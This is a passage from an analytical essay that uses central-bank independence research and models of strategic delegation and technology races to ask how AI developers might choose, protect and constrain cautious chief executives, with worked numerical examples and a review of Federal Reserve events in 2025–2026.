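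New Zealand adopted something close to this in a 1989 law, which Walsh describes in *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability* (1995). The finance minister and the governor of the central bank agreed on a written target and published it. Inflation was to stay between 0% and 2%, with exceptions for events such as a natural disaster or a change in sales taxes. The governor alone was responsible for meeting the target and could lose the job for missing it, but was free to decide how to meet it.

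An AI developer could copy parts of this by publishing its release thresholds, listing the exceptions beforehand and making one person answerable for them. The penalty would be harder to copy, because New Zealand had a consumer price index and nobody publishes a comparable index of the danger from AI models. A penalty based on accidents, or on the number of safety tests completed, would run into the measurement problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom described.

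Walsh also showed that a government can get the same result by dismissing any banker who lets inflation exceed a certain level. The government may welcome the extra jobs that the inflation creates, but it can still carry out the threat if it has other good candidates. Similarly, an AI developer's board could dismiss a chief executive who released a model above the agreed threshold, even if the launch succeeded and harmed nobody. The board might do that to a hired manager with several capable deputies, but it would find it much harder with a founder whom staff and investors regard as irreplaceable.

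In *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, Lars Svensson proposed a banker who cares about output as much as society does but is given a lower inflation target than society wants. In the example, the government sets a target of −2, the banker's usual temptation adds 2, and average inflation is zero. This banker still offsets half of every shock, and so does better than Rogoff's. By analogy, a board could choose a leader who weighs risks and benefits as it does, and tell that leader to aim for less risk than the board would accept. The board would again need a way to measure the risk.

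Herrendorf and Lockwood, in *Rogoff's Conservative Central Banker Restored*, found that appointing a conservative central banker can help even when the government can also use contracts and targets. In their model, employers and workers learn something about the coming shock before they agree wages, so the inflation bias varies. A fixed penalty can't cancel a temptation that keeps changing, but a banker who cares more about inflation gives in to it less. The temptation to release an AI model too early probably varies a lot too, and would be strongest just after a rival's launch or when the company is short of money.

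Some of these remedies don't involve choosing a person. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) studies a regulator that limits how far a developer may take a technology but can't commit to future limits. The developer might therefore stop early, or press on, to influence what the regulator does next. The paper's solution is a limit that adapts over time and that the developer can reach without penalty. The regulator then has no reason to abandon the policy later, whoever runs the developer.

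### Overruling the leader at a price

In 1992, the political economist Susanne Lohmann suggested a way to keep a conservative banker from doing too little in a crisis. The government would appoint the banker and keep the right to overrule the banker's decisions, but make that right difficult to use.

Suppose people expect inflation of 0.5 and the banker has λ = 0.25. In a quiet year, the banker sets inflation at 0.5. By then the government would prefer 1.25, and overruling the banker would reduce society's loss by about 1.1. After a severe shock of −4, the banker sets inflation at 1.3 when the government would prefer 3.25, and overruling would reduce the loss by about 7.6. If overruling costs 4, perhaps in political embarrassment, the government will leave the banker alone in the quiet year but step in after the severe shock. The banker knows this, and so raises inflation after such a shock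 just enough to make overruling not worth the price. The threat works without the government ever having to carry it out. (People who foresee this will expect slightly more than 0.5, which changes the figures a little.)

An AI developer could let its board overrule a cautious chief executive who refuses to release a model, but only by a three-quarters vote and with published reasons. The board would probably use this power to release a model that could help contain an epidemic, but not to beat a rival by two weeks. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee has the opposite power, to stop a release that managers want.

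In the example, the government's penalty for overruling the banker has to be between about 1.1 and 7.6. Below that range, the government would overrule the banker even in a quiet year, and above it, the banker would stay in charge even after the severe shock. A real board can't calculate these figures, so it might easily set the penalty too low or too high.

### Can the appointer keep its own appointee?

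If the government can overrule the central banker without consequence, the appointment achieves nothing. The government steps in every year, people expect it to, and average inflation goes back to 2. Bennett McCallum made a similar objection in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995), arguing that contracts between a government and its central bank "merely relocate" the temptation to break promises. A government that wants more inflation can decline to enforce the penalty. By the same reasoning, it can dismiss a conservative banker. An AI developer's board that appoints a cautious chief executive, then replaces them for refusing to release a model, hasn't committed itself to caution.

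McCallum also disputed that central banks need such devices, arguing that nothing forces a central bank to chase extra output just because people's expectations are already set. It can respond to shocks and otherwise keep inflation low. A board could likewise keep its promise to hold back a dangerous model, but it is much less certain that it would do so under pressure from rivals and investors.

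Walsh's answer to the problem of relocation is that institutions are harder to change than policies. To change an institution, a government may have to win a large majority or announce publicly that it is giving up on stable prices. Giordani and Spagnolo (2001), in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, replied directly to McCallum, arguing that political institutions can delay a government that wants to undo a delegation, reduce what it would gain, or stop it altogether. Their example of a credible delegation is the European Central Bank, whose independence is written into a treaty that no member state can change alone.

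This reply is less useful to a company whose board can dismiss the chief executive by majority vote at one meeting. To make a cautious appointment last, the company could give the leader a fixed term, require a larger majority for dismissal, or require a separate body to consent to it. These protections would have to be in place before the model that tempts the board exists. They would also have to be hard to repeal, or the board could repeal them and then dismiss the leader.

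Protecting a leader's independence also has risks. *Reflections on the Current Fashion for Central Bank Independence* criticises the theory of time inconsistency for encouraging a view of independence that ignores the dangers of giving central bankers as much discretion as possible. At an AI developer, the same rules would protect a reckless leader who had seemed cautious at the interview, or one whose caution kept a valuable medical model from the public for years.

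Walsh also found that a conservative banker would face the same difficulty as the government did, and so would want a successor who was more conservative still. With a typical shock of 4, a government with λ = 1 would choose a banker with λ of about 0.53. That banker would choose a successor at 0.33, who would choose one at 0.23, and so on until somebody cared only about inflation. Walsh concluded that a central bank shouldn't set its objectives alone. The same could happen at an AI developer whose directors choose their own successors, as the OpenAI Foundation's do. If each generation of directors chose people slightly more cautious than itself, the board could end up refusing to release models that its founders would have considered safe.

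## What central bank appointments show, and where the comparison fails

If Rogoff's theory is right, inflation should be lower in countries that protect their central bankers from politicians, and it should matter whom governments appoint. Economists have checked both predictions against decades of records. AI developers are too few and too young for a similar test, so central banks provide some of the best evidence on protected appointees, though they differ from AI developers in important ways.

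### Independence and inflation

In *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), Alesina and Summers compared 16 mostly rich countries, using inflation data from 1955 to 1988 (charted in Macmillan's *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence*). Inflation tended to be higher and more erratic where politicians controlled the central bank. Rogoff's model predicts bigger swings in output under a conservative central banker, but Alesina and Summers found little evidence that political control affected growth or unemployment.

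Lowering inflation may still put people out of work. *Declarations Are Not Enough* (Posen, 1995) cites studies in which more jobs were lost as inflation came down where the central bank was more independent.

*Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) scored the central bank laws of up to 72 countries from 1950 to 1989. It used 16 criteria, each scored from 0 (least independent) to 1 (most independent). On term length, a law scored 1 if the governor served more than eight years and 0 if the governor served at the appointer's discretion. On dismissal, it scored 0.83 if the governor could be dismissed only for reasons unrelated to policy and 0 if the government could dismiss the governor unconditionally.

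In rich countries, a higher overall score went with lower inflation. West Germany had the highest, 0.69, and its inflation averaged 3% in the 1980s. There were exceptions, such as Japan, which had the same inflation with a score of 0.18. In developing countries the law didn't predict inflation, although their typical score was almost the same as in rich countries.

Laws can be a poor guide to how long central bank governors serve. Argentina's law gave the governor a four-year term, but by tradition the governor offered to resign whenever the government, or even the finance minister, changed. Cukierman and colleagues therefore also counted how often each country changed its governor. Argentina averaged 0.93 changes a year, so its governors lasted about 13 months, while the United States averaged 0.13, or about one change every eight years. In developing countries, faster turnover went with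 higher inflation. The length of the legal term explained very little of the turnover.

A central bank's independence seems to decline seriously once the country replaces its governor more than 0.2 to 0.25 times a year. At that rate governors last only four or five years, about as long as the government, so each government gets to pick its own. Turnover is an imperfect measure of independence, because an obedient governor may keep the job for decades and a government may dismiss a governor for letting inflation rise. Still, anyone judging how well an AI developer protects its leader should look at who has left after a disagreement as well as at the company's charter.

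The legal score also combines the bank's independence with its goals. One of the 16 points is whether the law makes price stability the bank's main goal, which Cukierman and colleagues compare to the conservatism of Rogoff's banker. Posen quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's example of Russia's central bank, which was independent of the government but had no mandate for stable prices, and so did not keep inflation low. Similarly, protecting an AI developer's leader from dismissal would do little for safety if neither the leader's instructions nor the leader's own views favoured it.

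Many governments made their central banks more independent after the 1980s. The St. Louis Fed's *Central Bank Independence and Inflation* counts no advanced economies with strongly independent central banks in that decade and 13 by 2003. Among emerging and developing economies, the number with weakly independent banks fell from 32 to 6. Independence seems to explain much more of the fall in inflation in this second group than in the first, although Cukierman and colleagues had found that the law made no difference there. *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) offers a possible explanation, arguing that such reforms have the most effect where governments face moderate limits on their power, because governments under tight limits had less of a problem to begin with and those under hardly any can ignore the new law.

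### Who defends the central bank?

A country where opposition to inflation is strong may create an independent central bank, but it would have had low inflation even without one. Posen argued that this is roughly what happened, and that bankers were the most effective opponents of inflation. Inflation hurts banks, and governments listen to them about monetary policy.

To test this, Posen scored how well each country's financial sector could oppose inflation. A country gained a point if its banks could also deal in securities or insurance, which gives financial firms more interests in common. It gained up to one more point if a body other than the central bank supervised the banks, and another if it had a federal system, which gives lobbyists more places to lobby. He then subtracted the probability that two randomly chosen legislators belonged to different parties, because a national lobby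 does better with a few strong party leaders.

Using decade averages for 17 rich countries from 1950 to 1989, he found that an increase of one standard deviation in this score went with a rise of 0.10 in legal independence and a fall of 1.3 percentage points in annual inflation. Once he took the score into account, legal independence no longer predicted inflation.

The results are less consistent when Posen enters the four parts of the score separately. Broad banking powers predicted independence but not inflation, and keeping supervision away from the central bank did the reverse. Only a federal system clearly predicted both. With 68 observations, it is also hard to separate influences that tend to occur together. Posen's results probably show that the simple correlation overstates the effect of a law, but they don't show that the law has no effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Central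 Bank Independence and Economic Performance* similarly warns that studies of independence may have found only the immediate cause of low inflation.

A cautious leader of an AI developer would need defenders when caution became expensive. Bankers defended central banks because inflation cost them money. Most investors in an AI developer gain from a release, so they are unlikely to defend a leader who delays one. Researchers who would resign over a reckless release might defend that leader, provided the company couldn't easily replace them.

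### The people who get the job

Governments can influence an independent central bank by choosing who runs it. In *Bankers, Bureaucrats, and Central Bank Politics* (2013), the political scientist Christopher Adolph traced the careers of central bankers in dozens of countries. Those who had worked in private banks or finance ministries tended to deliver lower inflation than those from elsewhere in government. Adolph argued that this is because people absorb the views of their profession and want to please whoever might employ them next. Governments of the left and right chose different kinds of people, and so kept some control over policy even where they had no legal control over it.

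The second reason matters for an AI developer that hires its chief executive from outside. Even trustees with no financial stake may appoint someone who hopes to run a bigger technology company later. But Adolph's evidence has the same weakness as the studies of company managers, because a government that already wants low inflation may pick a banker to deliver it.

Ulrike Malmendier, Stefan Nagel and Zhen Yan largely avoided that problem in *The Making of Hawks and Doves* (2021). They studied the Federal Open Market Committee, the group that sets American interest rates, from 1951 onwards. For each member, they calculated the inflation a person would expect from the inflation in that member's lifetime, with recent years counting for more. Members who had lived through more inflation were more likely to vote for higher rates than colleagues at the same meeting, who had the same economic data.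 An extreme case is Henry Wallich, who grew up in Germany during the hyperinflation of 1923 and dissented 27 times as a governor of the Federal Reserve.

Nobody who runs an AI developer has lived through a catastrophe caused by AI. If people learn caution mainly from experience, even well-meaning leaders may be too relaxed until the first serious accident, and perhaps too strict after it.

A leader's beliefs about how the world works can matter as much as their goals. In *Choosing the Federal Reserve Chair* (2004), Christina Romer and David Romer compared what successive chairs believed with how they set policy. Arthur Burns, chair for most of the 1970s, disliked inflation but kept interest rates too low. He thought that wage bargaining was driving inflation and that higher rates would do little to stop it without too much economic harm. Paul Volcker, who took over in 1979, believed that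 the Federal Reserve could stop inflation and had to. The Romers also found that a nominee's earlier writings and testimony were generally a good guide to these beliefs.

The central bankers in Rogoff's model differ only in how much they dislike inflation, not in what they believe about the economy. An AI developer's board could choose a chief executive who fears a catastrophe but thinks that today's models can't cause one. That person would release a dangerous model as readily as somebody who didn't care. The board should therefore ask candidates what evidence would persuade them to hold a model back. The Romers' conclusion rests more on historical judgement than on statistics, because they had only a handful of Federal Reserve chairs to study.

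### Pressure on an appointee

A president who can't dismiss the Federal Reserve chair can still try to influence the chair through personal contact. For *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024), the economist Thomas Drechsel collected records of personal contacts between presidents and Fed officials from 1933 to 2016. Richard Nixon had about 160 such contacts and Bill Clinton had six.

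Many of those conversations were not about interest rates, so Drechsel focused on late 1971, when Nixon's tapes and Burns' diary show the president pressing Burns for lower rates before an election. He used that episode to estimate how pressure affects the economy at other times. He estimated that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, eventually raised prices by roughly 8% without raising output. The estimate depends heavily on one president and one chair, but it suggests that pressure can make a protected appointee behave much like an unprotected one.

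Nixon had appointed Burns himself. Cukierman and colleagues cite Burns as an example of how a government can gain by appointing someone known for independence and then using up that reputation. An AI developer could do something similar by giving a respected safety researcher the top job. Regulators and staff would relax, and the board could then press for faster releases until people stopped trusting the appointee.

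### The Federal Reserve in 2025 and 2026

Donald Trump has tried more openly than any recent president to influence the Federal Reserve. Texas Public Radio's *Senate confirms Kevin Warsh as next chair of the Federal Reserve* (2026) recounts that Trump appointed Jerome Powell as chair in his first term, then attacked him relentlessly for not cutting interest rates further. The Justice Department opened a criminal investigation into Powell's testimony about a building renovation. Prosecutors called the investigation legitimate, but a judge quashed the subpoenas after finding that their purpose was to "harass" Powell, according to CBS News' *Senate confirms Kevin Warsh as Fed chair* (2026). Republican senator Thom Tillis refused to let any Federal Reserve nominee through the banking committee until the department dropped the case in April 2026.

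The Senate confirmed Kevin Warsh as Powell's successor on 13 May, by 54 to 45. Warsh had worried about inflation as a governor from 2006 to 2011, but more recently he had moved closer to Trump, arguing that AI could make the economy grow faster without raising prices (WSOC-TV, *Who is Fed chair nominee Kevin Warsh?*). Trump expected lower rates, but on 16 September the committee voted unanimously to raise them by a quarter of a point, the first increase in three years (Mueller, *Warsh breaks with Trump to raise rates*, 2026).

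One explanation is that events mattered more than the appointment. Inflation was 2.4% in January, when Trump nominated Warsh. War with Iran then pushed up the price of oil, and inflation reached 4.2% in May before easing to 3.4% in August, according to CBS News' *What the Fed's interest rate hike reveals about Warsh, Trump and inflation*, so almost any chair might have raised rates. A second explanation is that Warsh had little choice, since he has only one of the committee's 12 votes. The Korea Times' *'In our lane'* (2026) reports that Trump blamed a "hostile board" and said he had told Warsh to "do what you want". The Romers' work suggests a third explanation, that Warsh's record as a governor was a better guide to his views than what he said while Trump was choosing a chair.

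Stephen Miran, who held Warsh's seat before him, behaved very differently. He joined the board in September 2025 while on leave from his job as a White House adviser. CBS News' *Senate confirms Kevin Warsh as Fed governor* reports that he dissented from every committee decision after joining, always in favour of lower rates. Trump had found an ally, but the other members outvoted Miran each time. Inflation was lower when Miran served, which may explain some of the contrast with Warsh.

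Trump also tried to create a vacancy. In August 2025 he announced that he was dismissing Lisa Cook, a governor whom Joe Biden had appointed, over allegations of mortgage fraud that she denies. No president had tried to dismiss a governor before. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Cook could stay while she contests the dismissal. Khaleej Times' *US Supreme Court rejects Trump's unprecedented bid to fire Fed's Cook* (2026) quotes Chief Justice John Roberts as writing that Trump had "failed to afford Cook the procedural protections" that the law gives her. The court didn't decide whether the allegations were true.

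On the same day, the court let Trump dismiss Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission. Six justices overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that had allowed Congress to protect the heads of independent agencies from dismissal. Sherman explains in *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now* (2026) that presidents can now dismiss such officials at will, except at the Federal Reserve. Roberts justified the exception by citing the Federal Reserve's unusual structure and its descent from the early national banks, according to WDIY's *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can stay in her job* (2026).

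The dispute over Cook was still open in late November 2026. PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026) reports that in October Trump set up a committee to investigate her and called a White House hearing for 5 November. Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won't Attend 'Unfair Hearing' in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026) gives the hearing date as 14 December. Cook's lawyers say that the committee has already made up its mind and that she won't attend unless the process changes, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026).

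Even if Trump removes her, he may not be able to fill the seat, because the Democrats won the Senate in November. The journalist Nick Timiraos suggested that their victory may be the strongest check yet on Trump's plans for the board, in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Kevin Warsh Inherits a Fed Board He Cannot Reshape* (2026).

So far the law has protected Cook, but only by one vote, and other people had to defend the Federal Reserve too. Tillis blocked nominations from his own party's president. Powell stayed on as a governor after his term as chair ended, which denied Trump another vacancy. This fits Posen's view that independence needs defenders, although the most visible defenders were judges, a senator and Powell rather than bankers.

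### How AI developers differ from central banks

Choosing a cautious leader is a separate decision from protecting a leader, so a difference between central banks and AI developers can strengthen the case for one and weaken the case for the other.

| At a central bank | At an AI developer | Case for choosing a cautious leader | Case for protecting the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official figures show inflation every month | Nobody can measure the risk of catastrophe directly | Stronger | Weaker |
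| There is no domestic competitor | Customers and staff can leave for a rival | Weaker | Weaker |
| Independence rests on statute | Protection rests mostly on company documents | Little changed | Weaker |
| The bank can reverse most decisions | Some releases are permanent | Stronger | Stronger for delays, weaker for releases |
| Appointers answer to voters | Appointers are founders, investors or trustees | Stronger for the public | Mixed |
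| A committee votes | One person usually decides | Stronger | Weaker |

Anyone can look up inflation and see within a couple of years whether a protected central banker is doing the job. No similar index measures the danger from AI models, so an AI developer takes a bigger risk when it protects its leader. It also can't set its leader a numerical target, as New Zealand did for inflation, so choosing a cautious person matters more. Test results and reports of near misses would help if outsiders could see them.

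Unlike the Federal Reserve, an AI developer has competitors, and its customers can switch to another company's model within hours. A long fixed term would protect a cautious leader from dismissal but not from losing customers, which might leave the company unable to pay for its next model. Cukierman and colleagues counted a central bank's control over its own budget as part of its independence. A developer that has to keep raising money from investors lacks that kind of independence, whatever its charter provides.

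Cook could stay in office because Congress had limited the reasons for dismissing her and a court enforced the limit. A company can write similar limits into its governing documents, but whoever holds enough votes can often rewrite them. A dismissed chief executive can sue for breach of contract, but courts generally award money rather than giving the job back. Congress also could not easily create an AI regulator with the Federal Reserve's protection against dismissal, because the ruling on Slaughter removed that protection from other agencies.

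The Federal Reserve can reverse a rate increase within weeks if it has raised rates too far, though the damage may last, as it did in the 1930s. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can't get it back, while one that delays a release can end the delay at any time. This is probably the best reason to want a more cautious leader at an AI developer than at a central bank. The reason is weaker for models that run only on the company's own computers, because the company can switch them off, and for delays that let a more reckless rival take the lead.

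The risk of permanent mistakes is also a reason to protect leaders more strongly when they refuse to release a model. A company could require a three-quarters vote to dismiss a chief executive for refusing a release, but only a simple majority to dismiss one for going ahead with it. A board could always evade this rule by giving another reason for the dismissal. Cook maintains that the mortgage allegations against her are a pretext for removing her because she wouldn't cut rates.

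Twelve people vote on American interest rates, so Miran could dissent at every meeting without changing the result. A chief executive has no equals who can outvote them. The choice of person therefore matters more at an AI developer, and so does being unable to undo a bad choice. Requiring several people to agree to the riskiest releases would make AI developers more like central banks in this respect.

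Voters have some control over who runs the Federal Reserve, because they elect the president who nominates its governors and the senators who confirm them. Congress also sets the bank's goals, so the governors are independent only in how they pursue them. The founders, investors and trustees who appoint an AI developer's leader don't answer to most of the people a dangerous model could harm. This gives the public more reason to want a leader who is more cautious than the appointers, but it gives the appointers no more reason to choose one. Protecting the leader from the appointers would take little democratic control away from the public, which has little now, but it would leave the leader answering to nobody. A central bank avoids this problem because a legislature sets its goals, and no legislature has yet done that for the leader of an AI developer.

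## Choosing a leader when rivals are racing

If an AI developer's rivals react to who runs the company, whoever appoints its leader may gain by choosing someone whose preferences differ from their own. Economists call this *strategic delegation*. Its purpose is to change what others do, whereas a government appoints a conservative central banker to keep itself from giving in to temptation later.

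### Appointing an aggressive manager

The economist John Vickers described strategic delegation in 1985. Two years later Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd, and separately Steven Sklivas, worked out what happens when competing owners all use it. In their models, owners first choose what to reward their managers for, and managers then decide how much to produce. Even owners who care only about profit want managers who also care about sales.

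Suppose two firms sell the same product. If neither sold anything, customers would pay 12 more than a unit costs to make, and each unit that either firm sells lowers the price by 1. If the firms make q₁ and q₂ units, the first firm's profit is:

profit = (12 − q₁ − q₂) × q₁

The first firm's most profitable output is (12 − q₂)/2, and the second firm's is (12 − q₁)/2. If both managers maximise profit, each firm makes 4 units and earns 16.

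Now the first owner hires a manager who values every sale at 3 more than the profit on it. This manager makes (15 − q₂)/2 units. The second firm's manager expects a crowded market and cuts back, so the first firm makes 6 units and the second makes 3. The first owner earns 18 and the second earns 9. If the second firm kept making 3 units, the first would earn even more by making 4.5, but the second firm's manager chooses 3 only because the first firm's manager won't stop at 4.5.

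The second owner can do the same. If both do, each picks a manager who values a sale at an extra 2.4.

| Managers | Output of each firm | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|
| Both care only about profit | 4 and 4 | 16 and 16 |
| First is aggressive, second cares only about profit | 6 and 3 | 18 and 9 |
| Both are aggressive | 4.8 and 4.8 | 11.52 and 11.52 |

Both owners are now worse off than when they started, but neither can improve matters alone. An owner who went back to an ordinary manager while the rival kept an aggressive one would earn only 10.24.

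Investors in an AI developer might reason in the same way. Hiring a chief executive known for spending heavily and releasing early could lead a smaller rival to stop trying to build the most powerful models. If the investors in every developer think like this, each developer ends up with a leader who is hastier than its investors would like. Customers gain in the example, because the firms sell more at a lower price, but hasty AI releases can also harm people who aren't customers.

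Strategic delegation works only if the rival knows about it. An owner could announce a bonus for sales and privately cancel it, and a rival would not back down if it suspected this. A person's reputation is harder to fake, so appointing a famously aggressive chief executive may be more convincing than a pay contract.

### When rivals answer restraint with restraint

An aggressive manager is worth hiring if the rival would respond by backing down. If the rival would become more aggressive instead, the owner should hire someone gentler, as Fershtman and Judd showed for firms that compete by setting prices.

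Suppose two firms have no production costs. Each sells 6 units when their prices are equal, and one more for every dollar it charges below its rival's price or one fewer for every dollar above. Managers who want only profit both charge $6, and each firm earns $36. Then the first owner hires a manager who hates price cuts and charges $9. The second manager can now charge more without losing many customers, and picks $7.50. The first owner earns $40.50, and the second earns $56.25. If both owners hire managers who dislike price cuts, each choosing the one that suits it best, the price rises to $12 and each firm earns $72.

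Restraint can therefore be in an owner's own interest, but the rival gained more from it than the owner who exercised it, so each owner would rather the other showed restraint first.

AI developers probably face both kinds of competition. Building an enormous data centre might make a rival give up, but a fast release seems more likely to provoke another. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important tests, Sam Altman declared a "Code Red" inside OpenAI and moved resources away from planned products to respond (Qi, 2026, *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*). If rivals match a developer's pace, its board has a selfish reason to appoint a visibly patient leader, who would encourage them to be patient too.

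### When the least careful developer sets the risk

Patience may achieve little if one impatient rival can cause a disaster. Polborn (2025) analyses this situation in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. Each developer chooses how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but beyond some unknown level they cause a catastrophe that hits everybody. Whether it happens depends only on the developer with the loosest restrictions.

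If there is no catastrophe, the developers compete for a prize. With two of them, the first wins with probability:

x₁^α / (x₁^α + x₂^α)

The number α measures how much a small lead matters. When α is 3, a developer whose restrictions are 10% looser than its rival's wins 57% of the time. Every developer's payoff is −1 if there is a catastrophe. Otherwise, the winner gets π and the losers get 0. A developer with π = 0.1 would accept a one-point increase in the percentage risk of catastrophe for a ten-point increase in its chance of winning. With π = 0.5, it would accept the same added risk for a two-point increase.

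Being stricter than a rival does not make a developer safer, because the rival's looser restrictions already determine the risk. It only makes the developer less likely to win, so the developer loosens its restrictions until they match the rival's, even if it fears a catastrophe much more than the rival does. The developers settle at a common level of restriction. The one with the highest π is the first to be tempted to loosen further, so how low the risk can stay depends entirely on the most reckless developer.

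Polborn works out the risk for a case in which it rises in proportion to x. With N developers, where π is the value that the most eager one puts on winning, the formula is:

risk = 1 / [1 + (N²/(N − 1)) × (1 + π/N)/(απ)]

With two developers and α = 3, the risk is 6.7% if the most eager developer has π = 0.1 and 23.1% if it has π = 0.5.

Polborn's model does not include the appointment of leaders, so applying it to that choice extends his argument. Suppose a board chooses π by choosing a leader, and the board itself values winning at 0.1. The table gives the board's expected payoff on Polborn's scale, where certain catastrophe is −1.

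| Value the two leaders put on winning | Risk of catastrophe | Expected payoff to a board that values winning at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 6.7% | −0.02 |
| 0.1 and 0.5 | 23.1% | −0.19 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 23.1% | −0.19 |

If both developers have eager leaders, replacing one of them with a cautious leader changes nothing. If both have cautious leaders, replacing one with an eager leader more than triples the risk for everyone. The board that appoints the eager leader is worse off too, because the rival's leader matches the new leader instead of backing down, and the board's developer still has a one-half chance of winning. So appointing an eager leader, which helped the first owner in the quantity example, doesn't help here, and a board that fears a catastrophe would do it only by misjudging the candidate.

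In this model, a board loses nothing by appointing a cautious leader, even when doing so brings no benefit, because the cautious leader keeps pace with the eager one and wins just as often. Two boards might even agree to appoint leaders who would accept no risk to win the prize. The risk would then fall to zero, each board's payoff would rise to 0.05, and neither would gain by later switching to a more eager leader.

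These figures are for the safest outcome the developers could sustain. There are always worse ones, because a developer can't lower the risk by holding back alone if everybody else is being as reckless as possible. Polborn thinks the developers would naturally settle on the safest outcome, but two cautious leaders who distrusted each other might not.

The risk also depends on how decisive a small lead is. If α is 30 instead of 3, a developer with 10% looser restrictions wins 95% of the time, and the risk with two cautious leaders rises from 6.7% to 41.7%. To bring the risk back down, both boards would have to find leaders who valued winning only about a tenth as much. When α is high enough, even leaders who care very little about winning go as far as the technology allows. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states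 racing to build a dangerous military technology and also finds that races are usually more dangerous when small leads decide them.

### Cautious preferences and binding commitments

In later work, Polborn and two colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion about what one careful developer can do. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people can. Each firm has limited resources to divide between speed and safety. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three teach, if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can be better off as a result.

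One reason for the difference is that in Polborn's earlier model, safety takes no resources directly, and a careful developer's restraint is wasted if any other developer is careless. When firms instead divide resources between speed and safety, a slower competitor gives the others less reason to hurry, so they can shift some resources from speed to safety.

The other reason is the commitment itself. In Polborn's main model, both developers choose at the same time and neither can bind itself. Suppose one developer in his example could permanently fix its restrictions at the level that carries a 6.7% risk, while its rival has an eager leader with π = 0.5. The rival would no longer need to accept a 23.1% risk to have a good chance of winning. Its best choice would be a risk of about 12%, which would give it an 85% chance of winning. If the committed developer's board valued winning at 0.1,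 it would prefer this outcome even though its company would probably lose, because the risk of catastrophe would be roughly half as large.

The commitment has to be binding. Once the rival has settled at 12%, a leader who cares only about outcomes would move the careful developer up to 12% as well, because that would improve its chance of winning without adding any risk. The rival would then go further to regain its lead, and both would end up back at 23.1%. So a leader who dreads a catastrophe is not enough to make the rival slow down. The board needs a leader who will keep to a limit even when breaking it would do no extra harm, or a rule that the leader can't break.

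Some people refuse to take part in something they think is wrong even when they know somebody else will do it, as a doctor may refuse to take part in an execution. A board looking for such a leader could ask candidates what they would do if a competitor had already released an equally dangerous model. Many thoughtful people would answer that holding back their own model would no longer protect anyone, which is sensible but gives a rival no reason to slow down.

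The two models also differ on how the number of developers affects risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and makes a catastrophe more likely. In Polborn's earlier model, the most dangerous number is two. With more competitors, slightly loosening safety standards is less likely to decide who wins, so the temptation to loosen them is weaker. Five developers with cautious leaders would face a risk of 4.5%, compared with 6.7% for two.

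In that calculation, the most reckless leader's preferences stay the same however many leaders there are. In practice, more companies mean more appointments that could go wrong. If each board has a one-in-five chance of picking an eager leader by mistake, the average risk is 12.6% with two developers and 13.5% with five. Having more competitors no longer lowers the risk, because the chance that at least one of the five has an eager leader is 67%.

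### Does competition outweigh the choice of leader?

A board's choice of leader may hardly matter if a cautious leader ends up behaving like the leaders of rival developers. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) presents a particularly stark version of this argument. In its model, a catastrophe would hurt the winner and the loser of the race equally, so the harm cancels out when a leader compares deploying first with deploying second. Leaders therefore deploy even when they expect the result to be worse than if nobody had deployed.

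A simplified version needs only a little algebra. Suppose a model has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, which the leader considers a loss of D, and deploying first is worth V if all goes well. If the leader is certain that a rival will otherwise deploy an equally dangerous model, the two options are worth:

deploy: (1 − p)V − pD

wait: −pD

Deploying is better by (1 − p)V, whatever D is, so two leaders could disagree completely about how bad a catastrophe would be and still make the same choice. Dziuda uses similar reasoning to explain why heads of AI companies warn about AI's dangers while rushing to build it. They would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

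The argument depends on the leader being certain that the rival will go ahead. If the rival would deploy only with probability r, waiting is worth −rpD, and the leader deploys only if:

(1 − p)V > p(1 − r)D

One leader thinks a catastrophe would be 10 times as bad as winning would be good, and another thinks it would be 50 times as bad. When p = 10%, they behave as follows.

| Chance that the rival deploys anyway | Leader with D = 10V | Leader with D = 50V |
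|---|---|---|
| 100% | Deploys | Deploys |
| 90% | Deploys | Deploys |
| 50% | Deploys | Waits |
| 0% | Waits | Waits |

The choice of leader makes no difference when the rival is almost certain to deploy or certain to hold back, but it matters between those extremes. Leaders of AI developers rarely know exactly what their rivals will do, so many real decisions may fall in that middle range. Anything that makes rivals more likely to hold back, such as outside inspection, could then give a cautious leader more room to act cautiously.

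The risks also don't cancel out if the two models aren't equally dangerous. If hurrying to be first raises the risk from 10% to 12%, a leader with D = 50V would wait, even when certain that the rival would deploy. But if the leader thinks the company's own model has a 5% risk and the rival's has 10%, deploying first looks like a way to prevent a catastrophe, and the more the leader fears one, the stronger the case for hurrying. A board that appoints someone because they worry about AI could therefore get a very hasty leader, if that person trusts nobody else to build it. The board should ask candidates how much safer they think their own company is, and why.

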